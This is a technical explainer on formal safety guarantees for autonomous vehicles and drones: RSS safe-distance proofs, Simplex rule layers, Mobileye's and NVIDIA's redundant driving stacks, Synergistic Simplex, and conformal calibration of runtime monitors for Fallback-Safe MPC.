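Hasuo's proof for two cars in one lane assumes the worst case for both cars. The rear car accelerates throughout the response time and then brakes gently, while the front car brakes hard from the start. Until the front car stops, it slows down faster than the rear car, so the rear car's speed relative to it can only increase. The gap may therefore only shrink, only grow, or grow and then shrink, so it is smallest either at the start or when the rear car stops. The formula ensures that the gap is positive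 at both moments, so it is positive throughout.

The lemma does not apply to a car that is already too close, for example because another driver has just cut in. The car should still brake, but under RSS the driver who cut in is responsible for any collision.

Sudden braking can cause an accident if the driver behind does not expect it. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore increase the braking force gradually and recalculate the safe distance to match. The car brakes earlier but more gently, so a false alarm does less harm than with emergency braking. This lets engineers use a more sensitive detection threshold, which misses fewer real hazards, and keep the system active at high speed. *Vision Zero* estimates that such a system could prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes, but this figure is projected from assumed failure rates, not measured.

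### RSS as the decision module of a Simplex design

RSS fits the Simplex architecture closely. In Eberhart and colleagues' version, the advanced controller is the normal self-driving software, which can be a black box. The baseline controller carries out the proper response. The decision module checks the distance condition, hands control to the baseline controller when the condition is about to fail, and returns control to the advanced controller once the condition holds with some margin.

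The response time replaces the one-period lookahead of other Simplex designs. The safe distance already assumes that the rear car accelerates as hard as it can for the half-second response time, which is the worst the advanced controller can do in that time. If the interval between checks and the delay before the brakes act total at most half a second, the decision module can wait for a check to fail and still switch in time.

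Engineers had proposed this use of RSS before, but Eberhart and colleagues were the first to prove formally that it is safe. They extended a logic for proving programs correct so that it could also describe a moving car and a manoeuvre that breaks off halfway. Each statement in the logic consists of a starting condition, a program, a final condition, an assumption about the surroundings, and a guarantee that holds while the program runs. Using the logic's rules, they derived a guarantee for the complete Simplex system from the conditional safety lemma for a proper response, without analysing the advanced controller.

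They also proved a design with two layers of backup for a car that has to pull over and stop at a particular place in traffic. The first backup guarantees that the car will reach that place without a collision if the other cars keep a constant speed. If one of them speeds up or slows down, a second backup takes over and follows the ordinary distance rule. The car may then miss its stopping place, but the rule still guarantees that it won't collide, under weaker assumptions. In experiments with an implementation of the design, the car stayed safe and reached its stopping place when that was possible.

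Like the drone's braking proof, these proofs take the measured positions and speeds as given, so they do not cover the faulty speed estimate.

### Friction, slopes and obedient drivers

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines how the formula works on real roads. Intel, which owned Mobileye, paid for the work and employed Weast. The aim was to improve RSS rather than replace it, but the objections are still substantial.

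One concerns the formula itself, which compares only the places where the two cars stop. Suppose the cars in the earlier example swap braking limits, so that the rear car can brake at 8 metres per second squared and the front car at no more than 4. The rear car would need 39 metres to stop and the front car 50, so the formula gives a safe distance of zero. But during the response time, the rear car accelerates while the front car brakes. By the end of it, the gap has shrunk by 0.9 metres and the rear car is travelling 3.5 metres per second faster than the front car. The gap shrinks by another 1.5 metres before the rear car slows to the front car's speed. If the gap was initially less than about 2.4 metres, the cars collide before that point.

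Koopman and colleagues' amended formula adds the distance lost during the response time to the distance lost before the speeds match. The rear car must keep the larger of this distance and the original one. The amendment applies only when the rear car has better brakes than the front car and is moving faster at the end of the response time. Hasuo's proof excludes that case by assuming that the front car brakes harder, but this assumption can fail when engineers adapt the braking limits to particular vehicles and roads.

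Braking also depends on the grip between tyres and road. If grip limits the rear car to 4 metres per second squared and the front car to 8 on level ground, a 10% downhill slope reduces these to about 3 and 7, and the safe distance rises from 43 to 59 metres. Bends also reduce the grip available for braking, because the tyres must turn the car as well as slow it. The two forces act at right angles, so tyres that can supply 5 metres per second squared in total, and need 3 for the bend, have 4 left for braking.

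The rear car cannot measure most of this in advance. The front car may have better brakes or tyres than its model suggests, and its braking also depends on how hard its driver can press the pedal. The rear car's own brakes may be worn, wet or overheated. Stopping depends on the strips of road under the tyres, but a local weather service reports only average conditions. In snow, the front car might brake on a cleared track while the rear car, slightly to the side, slides on ice.

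Measurements contain random errors too, and there is always some chance that a run of bad readings will cause an accident. Taking more readings reduces that chance, but a car may have to brake before it can collect enough to meet a target such as one failure in a billion hours.

Cars can collide even when every driver obeys the rules. Koopman and colleagues describe two cars crossing a steep valley with ice at the bottom. The rear car has left a long, safe gap, but it hits the ice halfway down and slides to the bottom. The front car, which has already slid through and part of the way up the other side, then slides backwards into it. RSS has a separate rule for vehicles moving towards each other, but neither car has enough grip to respond as that rule requires.

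Assuming the worst about everything would make the rule safe but useless. Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances between two cars travelling at 25 metres per second, with a response time of 0.5 seconds. The braking ranges below are in g, the acceleration due to gravity, and each distance is for the worst combination of braking values within those ranges.

| Rear car's braking | Front car's braking | Safe distance |
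|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 1 g or more | 727.2 m |

Passengers would not accept a gap of 727 metres on a dry summer road, so Koopman and colleagues propose dividing a car's intended operating conditions into many small regions, called micro-operational design domains. One might cover dry, flat roads and another icy hills. Engineers prove the safe distance for each region separately, and the car applies the distance for the region it estimates it is in. If conditions fall outside every region, the car switches to a defensive mode and normally stops.

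The car still has to identify the right region. Suppose it keeps the 40.5-metre gap for good grip, but a wet patch limits its braking to 0.3 g while the front car brakes at 1 g. In the worst case, it hits the front car at almost 19 metres per second (67 kilometres per hour). Koopman and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of region is probabilistic, even though the distance for each region is proved.

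Koopman and colleagues suggest basing that choice on prior knowledge as well as current measurements. In near-freezing weather, a car approaching a bridge would select a region that allows for ice before its sensors detect any. If a ball rolled into the street, the car would slow down in case a child followed. It could also test its brakes periodically. The component that makes this choice resembles the learned monitors that check the rules' assumptions. Koopman and colleagues left the mathematics of these decisions for future work.

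The Mobileye researchers who developed RSS accept that its guarantee does not cover perception errors or hardware faults. In *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a system that fails in one of every 100 dangerous situations. It would still prevent most accidents as an aid to a human driver, but they call that failure rate unacceptable in a self-driving car.

### Mobileye's Primary, Guardian and Fallback

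In its safety methodology, Mobileye separates errors of perception from errors of driving policy, the part of the system that decides what to do. It aims for no policy errors, since a car that follows RSS should never cause an accident through its decisions. This claim depends partly on how Mobileye classifies errors, because a crash counts as a perception error if the policy responded correctly to a wrong distance estimate.

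For perception, Mobileye aims for a long average time between failures and relies on redundancy. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the company has built one development vehicle that can drive on cameras alone and another that can drive on radar and lidar alone. The production design combines the two, with the cameras as the main system. Mobileye multiplies the two miss rates to get the chance that both systems miss a critical object. If each misses one object in 10,000, both miss the same object one time in 100 million, but only if their misses are independent.

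Designers also have to decide what the car should do when its systems disagree. A majority vote works when three systems answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake hard, but fails when each system gives a different answer. For example, three systems might draw the current lane in three different places, and averaging them could produce a lane that doesn't exist. The lane's position matters to RSS because it determines which vehicle counts as the car in front.

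In *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, a 2024 presentation, Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz propose a replacement for the vote. The Primary system predicts where the lane is, and the Guardian checks whether the prediction is valid. If it isn't, the car uses the prediction of a third system, the Fallback. Mobileye describes the same arrangement for complete driving plans, where the Primary and the Fallback each propose a path. For a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote. If the camera and radar agree on whether to brake, the car follows them, and if they disagree, it follows the lidar.

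Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz state that if each system fails with probability at most ε, and the failures are independent, the combination's failure probability is proportional to ε². One failure alone does no harm. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback supplies a good one. If only the Guardian is wrong, it rejects a good answer, but the Fallback's is also good. If only the Fallback is wrong, the car never uses its answer. At least two systems must fail together, and there are three possible pairs, so the combined probability is about 3ε², or about three in a million when ε is one in 1,000.

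The result depends heavily on the three systems failing independently. If one failure in ten came from a shared cause that made all three fail, such as heavy spray, the combined probability would be at least 100 in a million, more than 30 times higher.

The Fallback is another self-driving system, rather than the simple verified controller of a standard Simplex design. Under the published rule, nothing checks its output before the car uses it. Neural networks detect vehicles and other objects from the camera images, and Mobileye also uses them in planning. One network can produce steering and braking commands directly, but Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz consider it unreliable and useful only as an extra. The RSS calculations form a hand-written rule envelope inside a largely learned system.

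The Fallback takes control when the Guardian rejects the Primary's answer. Mobileye's descriptions of the scheme do not specify how the Guardian judges validity, what threshold it uses, whether it is a neural network, or when the Primary regains control. They also give no measured failure rates for the three systems. Without these rates and evidence that the failures are independent, the ε² result describes an ideal design and does not establish how safe a particular car is.

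### NVIDIA's paired driving stacks

NVIDIA's driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA also runs two systems side by side. In *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*, Ali Kani describes an end-to-end learned system paired with a "parallel classical safety stack", where a stack is a complete set of software for perceiving the surroundings and planning a path. The learned stack produces a path directly from sensor data. The classical stack divides the work into separate modules and applies explicit rules, which makes its decisions easier to trace and check.

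The classical stack may include learned components. NVIDIA describes it as a safety-certified stack for perception and planning. In its safety report, NVIDIA says that its driving software uses more than 20 neural networks alongside conventional algorithms to perceive the surroundings, and that a planning module then scores possible paths. The report does not specify which networks each stack in the CLA uses. Any rule that uses these networks' outputs depends on perception, as RSS does.

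Three accounts of NVIDIA's system describe the change of authority differently. Chief executive Jensen Huang said that a "policy and safety evaluator" returns control to the simpler stack when confidence is low (TechInformed, *CES 2026 Nvidia's Jensen Huang unveils autonomous vehicle and robotics push*, 2026). Sarah Tariq, who leads the driving software, said in a demonstration that the car chooses the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the learned stack's (RoboHorizon, *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed*, 2026). Ksenia Se, who interviewed Kani during a test drive in San Francisco for the newsletter Turing Post, gives the example of a junction where the law forbids turning right on red. The learned stack might detect a gap and plan the turn, but the classical stack blocks it.

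The confidence switch, the path comparison and the veto may all be parts of one mechanism, but they protect against different mistakes. If the learned stack confidently proposes a dangerous path, a switch based on its confidence would leave it in control. A comparison would reject the path only if the classical stack's path scored better, and a veto would reject it only if it broke a written rule. The veto is the closest of the three to a rule envelope and the easiest to check, because engineers can list what it forbids.

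NVIDIA's own descriptions of the paired stacks do not explain how the car measures confidence, how it weighs safety against comfort or what threshold triggers the switch. They also give no rule for returning control to the learned stack and no figures for how often the classical stack intervenes. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the arrangement's miss rate or false-alarm rate. Se noticed some hesitation and unnecessary braking on the test drive, but the account does not link these to either stack.

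*SafetyNet* (2021) reports results for a similar design, in which a fallback layer checks each path proposed by a learned planner and replaces it if necessary. The most common reasons for a replacement were that the path left the drivable surface, overlapped the predicted position of another road user, left too small a gap, required an impossibly abrupt steering movement or hit a stationary obstacle. In simulation, the fallback layer reduced collisions by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but it made overly passive driving 29.5% more common. These figures don't transfer to NVIDIA's cars, which use a different planner and undisclosed rules.

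According to RoboHorizon, the two stacks in the CLA also share a single NVIDIA Orin chip, so a fault in the chip could affect both at once. RoboHorizon reports that the car has no lidar. For now, the last fallback is the driver, who must supervise the car and take over when necessary. NVIDIA plans a different design for cars that drive without supervision. As Se describes it, the reference design has two of the company's newer Thor chips, so that one computer can continue if the other fails. It also has 14 cameras, 9 radars and a lidar.

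## Synergistic Simplex: letting the rule layer use learned outputs

RSS can only keep a safe distance from vehicles that the perception system has found. Perception Simplex applies the Simplex architecture to obstacle detection to address this gap. A learned layer drives the car, while a separate rule layer detects obstacles using conventional geometry and stops the car if the learned layer misses one in its path. Synergistic Simplex, an extension from May 2026, is meant to avoid needless stops by letting the two layers exchange information. Its rule layer uses some of the learned layer's outputs, which is unusual for a safety design.

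### A detector with known limits

The rule layer's detector, Depth Clustering, uses lidar but no neural network. A spinning lidar sends out a vertical stack of laser beams, and each beam measures the distance to the first point it hits. Starting with the lowest beam, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next. The slope is close to zero on a flat road and close to 90 degrees on the back of a van. If the slope changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm marks the upper point and every point above it as part of an obstacle.

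*Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves when this method works. Suppose two neighbouring beams hit a vertical surface. The line from the last road point to the first obstacle point has some slope *s*, and the line between the two obstacle points has a slope of 90 degrees. The slope therefore changes first by *s* and then by 90 − *s*. One of these changes must be at least 45 degrees, far above the threshold, so the algorithm cannot miss the obstacle.

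The beams spread out with distance, so an obstacle further away has to be taller for two of them to hit it. Bansal and colleagues express this as a linear bound, under which the algorithm always detects an obstacle at distance *x* if its height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. The lidar in their later simulations has 32 beams covering about 41 degrees, so neighbouring beams are roughly half a metre apart at 21 metres.

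For the proof to hold, every beam that hits a solid surface must return strongly enough to register, which fog, dust or a highly transparent object can prevent. At least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle. The obstacle must be steeper than the 10-degree threshold and too wide to fit between neighbouring readings, which means 17 centimetres at 75 metres for the lidar on Waymo's cars. The proof covers only the separation of obstacles from road. The complete program then groups points and filters out noise, and the proof doesn't guarantee that these steps keep every real obstacle.

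Bansal and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. Automatic scoring counted 7,402 as detected and 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected the 163 by hand and concluded that none were real misses. They attributed 153 to labels that were larger than the real object or out of place, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. The result agrees with the proof, although the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves and did not test the algorithm in bad weather.

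### The safe speed and the full stop

A known detection range leads to a speed limit, because the car must be able to stop within it. If the rule layer reacts in time *t* and the car brakes at rate *a*, its speed *v* must satisfy

*vt* + *v*²/2*a* ≤ *D*,

where *D* is the distance at which detection is certain, minus a safety margin. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, apply this to an obstacle 0.75 metres high, such as the back of a saloon car. With braking of 7.5 metres per second squared and a reaction time of 0.01 seconds, the limit is 17.71 metres per second (64 kilometres per hour), which corresponds to a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar can measure distances up to 100 metres, so it is the gaps between beams that keep the limit this low.

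A reaction time of 0.01 seconds is optimistic. The slowest times Bansal and colleagues measured for the rule layer's detection and fault handling add up to 0.048 seconds, which lowers the limit slightly, to 17.4 metres per second. The interval between lidar scans matters more. At two scans a second, the rate in the later tests of Synergistic Simplex, a new obstacle could go unrecorded for half a second, which would lower the limit for the same lidar to about 14.4 metres per second.

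Weather lowers the limit further. By Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb, haze cuts lidar range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. A range of 10 metres would allow a speed of about 12 metres per second. At a range of 1 metre, even the lowest beam, which meets the road at 3.9 metres, would fall short, so the algorithm would have no ground point to start from and the guarantee would no longer hold. The car also has to know its current lidar range, which the paper leaves to other work.

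Whenever either layer updates its list of obstacles, the rule layer compares the two lists. If the learned layer has missed an obstacle that the car might hit before it could stop, the rule layer brakes. If the learned layer has found the obstacle, the rule layer does not intervene, even if the car is going to hit it. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. The rule layer brakes until the learned layer detects the deer. It then releases the brakes, because hitting the deer may be better than colliding with other vehicles and the rule layer cannot determine which is worse. The guarantee therefore covers obstacles that the learned layer misses but not bad decisions about those it finds.

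Bansal and colleagues tested the design in 2,400 simulated runs towards a stationary vehicle, and in some runs they deleted the vehicle from the learned layer's output. When the car started below 17.71 metres per second, the runs with the deletion had outcomes as good as those in which the car braked from the first moment. Above that speed, the car collided more often in the runs with the deletion. *Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (2023) adapts the detection guarantee to air taxis.

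### A second attempt before the override

Perception Simplex can respond to a missed obstacle only with a full stop. Its rule layer also has no information about lanes, so it may stop the car for a vehicle parked safely to one side. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) adds two links between the layers to reduce such stops.

The first link carries constraints from the rule layer to the learned planner. When the rule layer rejects a proposed action, it sends back the constraint that the action would violate, such as the position of a missed obstacle. The planner then proposes another action. If the new action passes the check, the car carries it out. Otherwise, the rule layer brakes.

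The safety proof for this link assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action and that a safe action is always available. The car carries out either an action that has passed the check or the rule layer's own safe action, so every outcome is safe, even if the planner's second attempt is poor.

But the proof evaluates both attempts from the same state, as if replanning took no time. At 17.7 metres per second, a car travels almost 1.8 metres while the planner spends a tenth of a second on a new plan. A real system would need a deadline for the second attempt and would have to start braking earlier to allow for it, but the published algorithm includes neither.

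### Which learned outputs the rule layer may use

The second link carries lane boundaries from the learned layer to the rule layer, which uses them to sort missed obstacles into three zones. The rule layer brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further to the side.

According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards prohibit a safety layer from using unverified learned outputs like these, because a fault could then spread from the learned layer to the layer meant to catch it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is less strict. It allows a monitor to contain machine learning, but calls for an analysis of whether one cause could disable both the monitor and the component it checks.

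Bansal and colleagues try to define when such a link is harmless. They represent the software as a graph, with an arrow from one function to another if the second depends on the first and can inherit its faults. Each arrow has a probability that a fault passes along it. The rule layer guards the learned obstacle detector. Whether the rule layer may use another function's output depends on how the arrows connect that function to the detector.

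If arrows lead from the other function to the obstacle detector, the function is upstream and the rule layer must not use its output. For example, a learned filter might delete a stalled car's points while cleaning up the lidar data. The learned detector would then miss the car, but a rule layer that works from the raw data would still find it. If the rule layer used the filtered data, both could miss the car because of one fault. Perception Simplex makes the probability of harm from such a fault zero, and using the filtered data would make it positive.

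If arrows lead from the obstacle detector to the other function, that function is downstream, and sending its output to the rule layer would create a loop. Bansal and colleagues' graph cannot represent loops because it describes a single pass through the software. They exclude such outputs and leave the question for future work. Perception Simplex does compare obstacles with the car's planned path, which is a downstream output, but it does this to test the path and does not use the path as evidence about the surroundings.

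Bansal and colleagues call the two functions independent and allow the link if no chain of arrows connects them in either direction. They place lane detection in this group. By their theorem, if lane detection works and only the learned obstacle detector fails, the probability of an unsafe outcome is zero, the same as in Perception Simplex.

The designs differ when both learned functions fail. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane fault by itself makes the car's plan unsafe, and *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle makes the plan unsafe if nothing corrects it. Let *f*₃ be the probability that the lane fault also makes the rule layer disregard the obstacle. The table shows the probability of an unsafe plan for the invented values *f*₁ = 0.5, *f*₂ = 0.8 and *f*₃ = 0.5.

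| What fails | No rule layer | Perception Simplex | Synergistic Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane detection only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Obstacle detection only | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Without a rule layer, the plan stays safe only if neither fault takes effect, which has probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Perception Simplex corrects the missed obstacle, leaving a risk of 0.5 from the lane fault. In Synergistic Simplex, the missed obstacle causes harm only if the lane fault also misleads the rule layer, which has probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The plan then stays safe with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the risk is 0.7.

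The proof does not guarantee that the increase in risk is small, although Bansal and colleagues call it marginal. If a lane fault always misleads the rule layer (*f*₃ = 1), the risk is 0.9, the same as with no rule layer. On a straight road, where a brief lane error rarely does harm by itself, *f*₁ might be only 0.05. With the other two values unchanged, the risk would rise from 0.05 under Perception Simplex to 0.43.

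They also argue that the guarantee is unchanged, because Perception Simplex never covered lane faults. It didn't cover a car drifting out of its lane, but its stopping proof has no condition about lanes. Below the speed limit, the car stops for a missed stationary obstacle in its path even if lane detection has failed. In the same situation, Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle, because the faulty lane boundaries place the obstacle in the next lane. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 consists of harm that Perception Simplex would have prevented by stopping for missed obstacles.

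### Results in two simulators

Bansal and colleagues tested the lane link in the CARLA driving simulator, with the neural network TransFuser++ as the learned layer. An obstacle was parked in either the car's lane or the next one, in clear daylight with no other traffic. To imitate a missed detection, they recorded the network's driving on an empty road and replayed the same actions with the obstacle present. They ran each arrangement 10 times for each obstacle position.

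| Arrangement | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes completed, obstacle in next lane | Average time of completed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

When the obstacle was in the next lane, no arrangement caused a collision, so the stops under Perception Simplex were unnecessary. The lane link avoided most of them by releasing the throttle instead of braking. The rule layer still braked in a few runs when the detected lane boundaries put part of the obstacle in the car's lane. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, neither Simplex design completed a route, because each run ended when the car stopped.

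TransFuser++ cannot accept outside constraints, so Bansal and colleagues tested the other link separately in nuPlan, a simulator with a planner that can. With the obstacle in its own lane, the car completed 29 of 39 routes (74%). It succeeded when the planner started a lane change before the car reached the point where the rule layer would brake. They contrast this with the zero completions in CARLA, but the two tests used different planners. They report no nuPlan runs without the link, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the link itself.

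The two links have not yet run together, and their proofs rest on different assumptions. The first proof assumes that the check never approves an unsafe action, but once the check uses learned lane boundaries, a fault in those boundaries can make it approve one. In the combined design, both proofs therefore hold only if the lane boundaries are correct.

### Correct lanes, working sensors and static obstacles

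Bansal and colleagues defend the assumption that detected lanes are correct by comparing it with the usual assumption that the brakes work. They argue that a car with faulty lane detection is already in danger, whether or not its rule layer uses the lanes. But engineers can specify and test brakes in ways that don't work for a neural network. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the safety process for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They note that no current perception system can guarantee a requirement such as detecting every pedestrian within 50 metres, so they estimate failure probabilities instead. Lane detection would need similar treatment, because worn markings, roadworks and snow are common.

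The lidar is upstream of the guarded function, as the faulty filter was. TransFuser++ uses camera and lidar data, and the rule layer uses lidar, so a lidar fault could affect both obstacle detectors. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that sensors do not fail.

Both designs guarantee safety only for obstacles that are stationary or moving away. Bansal and colleagues say this makes them suitable for motorways where a barrier separates oncoming traffic. Even there, another driver can cut in closer than the car's stopping distance and then brake.

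The assumption becomes more important when the rule layer sorts obstacles by lane. Stopping for a parked van in the next lane is wasteful, but stopping for a child there who is about to step out is sensible. The rule layer cannot tell them apart because it detects obstacles without identifying them. If the learned layer misses the child, Synergistic Simplex releases the throttle, as it would for the van.

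### Two outputs of one network

Bansal and colleagues state that lane and obstacle detection are independent in TransFuser++. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) describes a network with an encoder that combines the camera image and lidar data into internal features. Separate output branches use these features to produce a map of the road and its lane markings, boxes around vehicles, and a driving path. Jaeger and colleagues first trained the encoder on the perception tasks together, then trained the whole network on those tasks and driving.

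Neither the lane branch nor the vehicle branch feeds the other, so they satisfy Bansal and colleagues' definition of independence, which rules out a path from one output to the other but allows both to depend on the same component. Here both depend on the encoder. If glare corrupts its features, the network may miss a stopped car and also misplace the lane boundary beside it. The rule layer may not use the encoder's features directly, because the encoder is upstream of the obstacle detector, but an encoder fault can still reach the rule layer through the lane branch.

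According to exida's *iso 26262 independence and related terms*, independence under ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, rules out both cascading failures, where one component's failure causes another's, and common-cause failures, where one event disables both. Freedom from interference is a weaker property that rules out only cascading failures. The definition in *Synergistic Simplex* is closer to freedom from interference.

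A shared upstream component makes the bottom row of the risk table apply more often, just as heavy spray could make Mobileye's three systems fail together. The CARLA tests could not reveal this effect because the researchers created the missed obstacle by replaying recorded driving, which did not affect the encoder or its lane output.

Outputs that share an encoder can still fail separately. Jaeger and colleagues show a night-time example from an earlier version of the network in which the road map was accurate but the planned path led into the opposite lane. However, *See Yourself in Others* (2021) found that features from several visual tasks help to predict where one of them will fail, which suggests that errors in different outputs are often related. Neither result measures how often TransFuser++ gets lanes and obstacles wrong at the same moment. Engineers could measure this by recording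 both kinds of error on the same frames, especially in glare, rain and darkness.

A separate lane detector with its own network would remove the shared encoder but would need more computing. Cars commonly use one encoder for several tasks partly because computing time is limited, according to *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Even separate networks may tend to fail on the same inputs. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reports that the correlation between two networks' errors was hard to reduce below 0.5, even with different architectures and training data.

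## Fallback-Safe MPC: setting the alarm threshold from recorded failures

Synergistic Simplex depends on a lidar that still detects obstacles when the neural network misses them. A small delivery drone may have no second sensor, so when its vision network fails, it can no longer estimate its position. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a controller for this case that keeps a fallback plan ready that works without vision. A learned monitor triggers the plan when the images look unfamiliar. The alarm threshold comes from recorded failures, which makes it possible to bound the probability that the whole system breaks a safety limit.

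### A plan that works without vision

Model predictive control (MPC) solves an optimisation problem to find the sequence of commands for the next few seconds that best serves the task without breaking any limit. The machine carries out only the first command, then measures its state again and computes a new sequence.

Ordinary MPC needs a usable estimate of the state at every step. In one of Sinha and colleagues' simulations, a drone's vision system failed during landing and began to report random positions. A standard controller that allowed only for small errors kept steering by those positions, and the drone crashed.

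Waiting until after a failure to look for a fallback can also end in a crash. In a second simulation, the drone had to cross a two-metre-wide strip of ground, such as a busy road, and its fallback was to land. One controller flew normally and computed a landing plan only once vision had failed. By then no plan could avoid the road, so the drone came down on it.

Fallback-Safe MPC computes two plans at every step. The nominal plan carries out the task using the vision network's position estimate. The fallback plan uses only measurements that remain reliable when vision fails, which for this drone are its orientation and velocity. The fallback plan must end in a recovery set, which contains states where the machine can stay safe indefinitely by following a known, simple policy that also works without vision. A drone that has landed beside the road and switched off its motors is in a recovery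 set, because it can no longer fly into anything. For the aborted landing, the recovery set was the airspace above two metres, and the policy was to keep climbing.

In flight, the drone is usually outside the recovery set but must be able to reach it in time without breaking a limit. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) uses the term "recoverable set" for the states from which this is possible.

Both plans begin with the same command. The drone carries it out and stores the rest of the fallback plan. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the drone follows the stored plan, which was computed while the position estimate was still good, and then applies the recovery policy. If there is no alarm, the controller computes a new pair of plans. If a fallback plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step until the alarm, because the controller can always keep the rest of the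 old fallback plan and add a step of the recovery policy at the end. Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe sequence, but it assumes that the machine's state remains known.

The fallback plan has to work for every disturbance and every ordinary estimation error within stated limits. In the road simulation, the vision system could be wrong by 5 centimetres, and wind could push the drone 5 centimetres per step while it flew blind. Over a fallback of 11 steps, or 1.65 seconds, these add up to about 0.6 metres, so the drone has to aim at least that far beyond the edge of the road. It slowed down on the near side, where it could still land, and crossed once it had a plan that reached the far side. The guarantee therefore makes the drone somewhat slower even when vision works.

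These two simulations used a perfect monitor, so they test the planning but not the alarm. They also depend on the error tolerance the designer chooses, because a perception fault occurs when the estimation error exceeds it. A wide tolerance makes normal flight more cautious, and a narrow one triggers the fallback more often. The guarantee does not cover a fire on the landing pad if the position estimate is right, because there is no perception fault.

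### Conformal prediction

The stored plan helps only if the alarm comes in time, which depends on the threshold for the monitor's anomaly score. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from the ranks of recorded scores.

Suppose engineers have recorded the anomaly scores of 49 perception faults and set the alarm threshold at the fourth-lowest score. A 50th fault then occurs in service. If it is the same kind of event as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 50. The monitor misses the fault only if its score is among the lowest four, which has a probability of 4/50, or 8%.

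This argument requires the 50 scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the scores is equally likely, but it doesn't require knowing how they are distributed. Scores sampled independently from the same conditions meet this requirement, but if snow tends to produce lower scores than rain, the score from a fault in snow is not exchangeable with the scores from 49 faults in rain.

The 8% is an average over all the sets of 49 faults that the engineers might have recorded. Feldman and colleagues note that the true miss rate varies from set to set, following a known curve, the Beta distribution. In this example, about one set in four would give a rate above 10%, and about one in 20 a rate above 15%. The engineers have only one set and cannot tell whether its rate is this high.

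More recordings reduce this uncertainty. With nine recorded faults and the threshold at the lowest score, the average miss rate is 10%. To be 95% confident that their own threshold misses no more than 10% of faults, the engineers would need 29 recorded faults. Conformal prediction can work with so few examples partly because it guarantees only the average miss rate.

### One score from each recorded run

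Sinha and colleagues adapted a calibration method that Luo and colleagues developed for warning systems. The original method covers a single decision about whether to warn, but the drone's monitor makes one at every step of a flight.

The scores within a flight are not independent. When rain starts, dozens of consecutive images may score high together. If engineers counted each image as a separate example, 49 flights might yield a thousand scores from only 49 rain showers, and a new score would no longer be equally likely to take any rank among them.

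Sinha and colleagues solve this by using only the first perception fault in each run. They find the first step at which the estimation error exceeded the tolerance and keep the anomaly score from that step. A run without a fault contributes no score. If the runs are independent, the scores they keep are too, and the ranking argument applies.

One score per run is enough because safety depends only on whether the monitor raises the alarm by the first faulty step. If it does, the drone can still use a plan based on a good estimate. An earlier alarm also leads to a safe fallback, although the fallback may be unnecessary. The monitor can therefore miss a fault only if the score at the first faulty step is below the threshold, and conformal prediction bounds the probability that this happens.

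Using the first fault also keeps the threshold from being too high. In worsening rain, later images would probably have higher scores than the first one that caused a fault. A threshold based on those later images could delay the alarm until the position estimate had been wrong for several seconds.

The method does not bound false alarms, which become more likely in longer runs because every step is another chance to cross the threshold. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) sets the threshold from normal runs alone, which bounds false alarms but not missed failures.

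### The end-to-end bound

Let *A* be the number of recorded faults and *δ* the risk setting. The threshold sits near the *δ*-quantile of the fault scores, so roughly a fraction *δ* of the recorded faults scored lower. Sinha and colleagues prove that the system stays within all its limits for a whole run with probability at least

1 − *δ* − 1/(*A* + 1) − TV.

TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of recorded and new faults, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

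With 49 recorded faults, 1/(*A* + 1) is 0.02. For a total risk of 10%, the engineers therefore set *δ* to 0.08, which puts the threshold at the fourth-lowest score, as before. If new faults resemble the recorded ones, TV is zero and the system stays safe with probability at least 90%. The extra 2% allows for rounding, which isn't needed here because 8% of 50 is a whole number, but is needed for other values.

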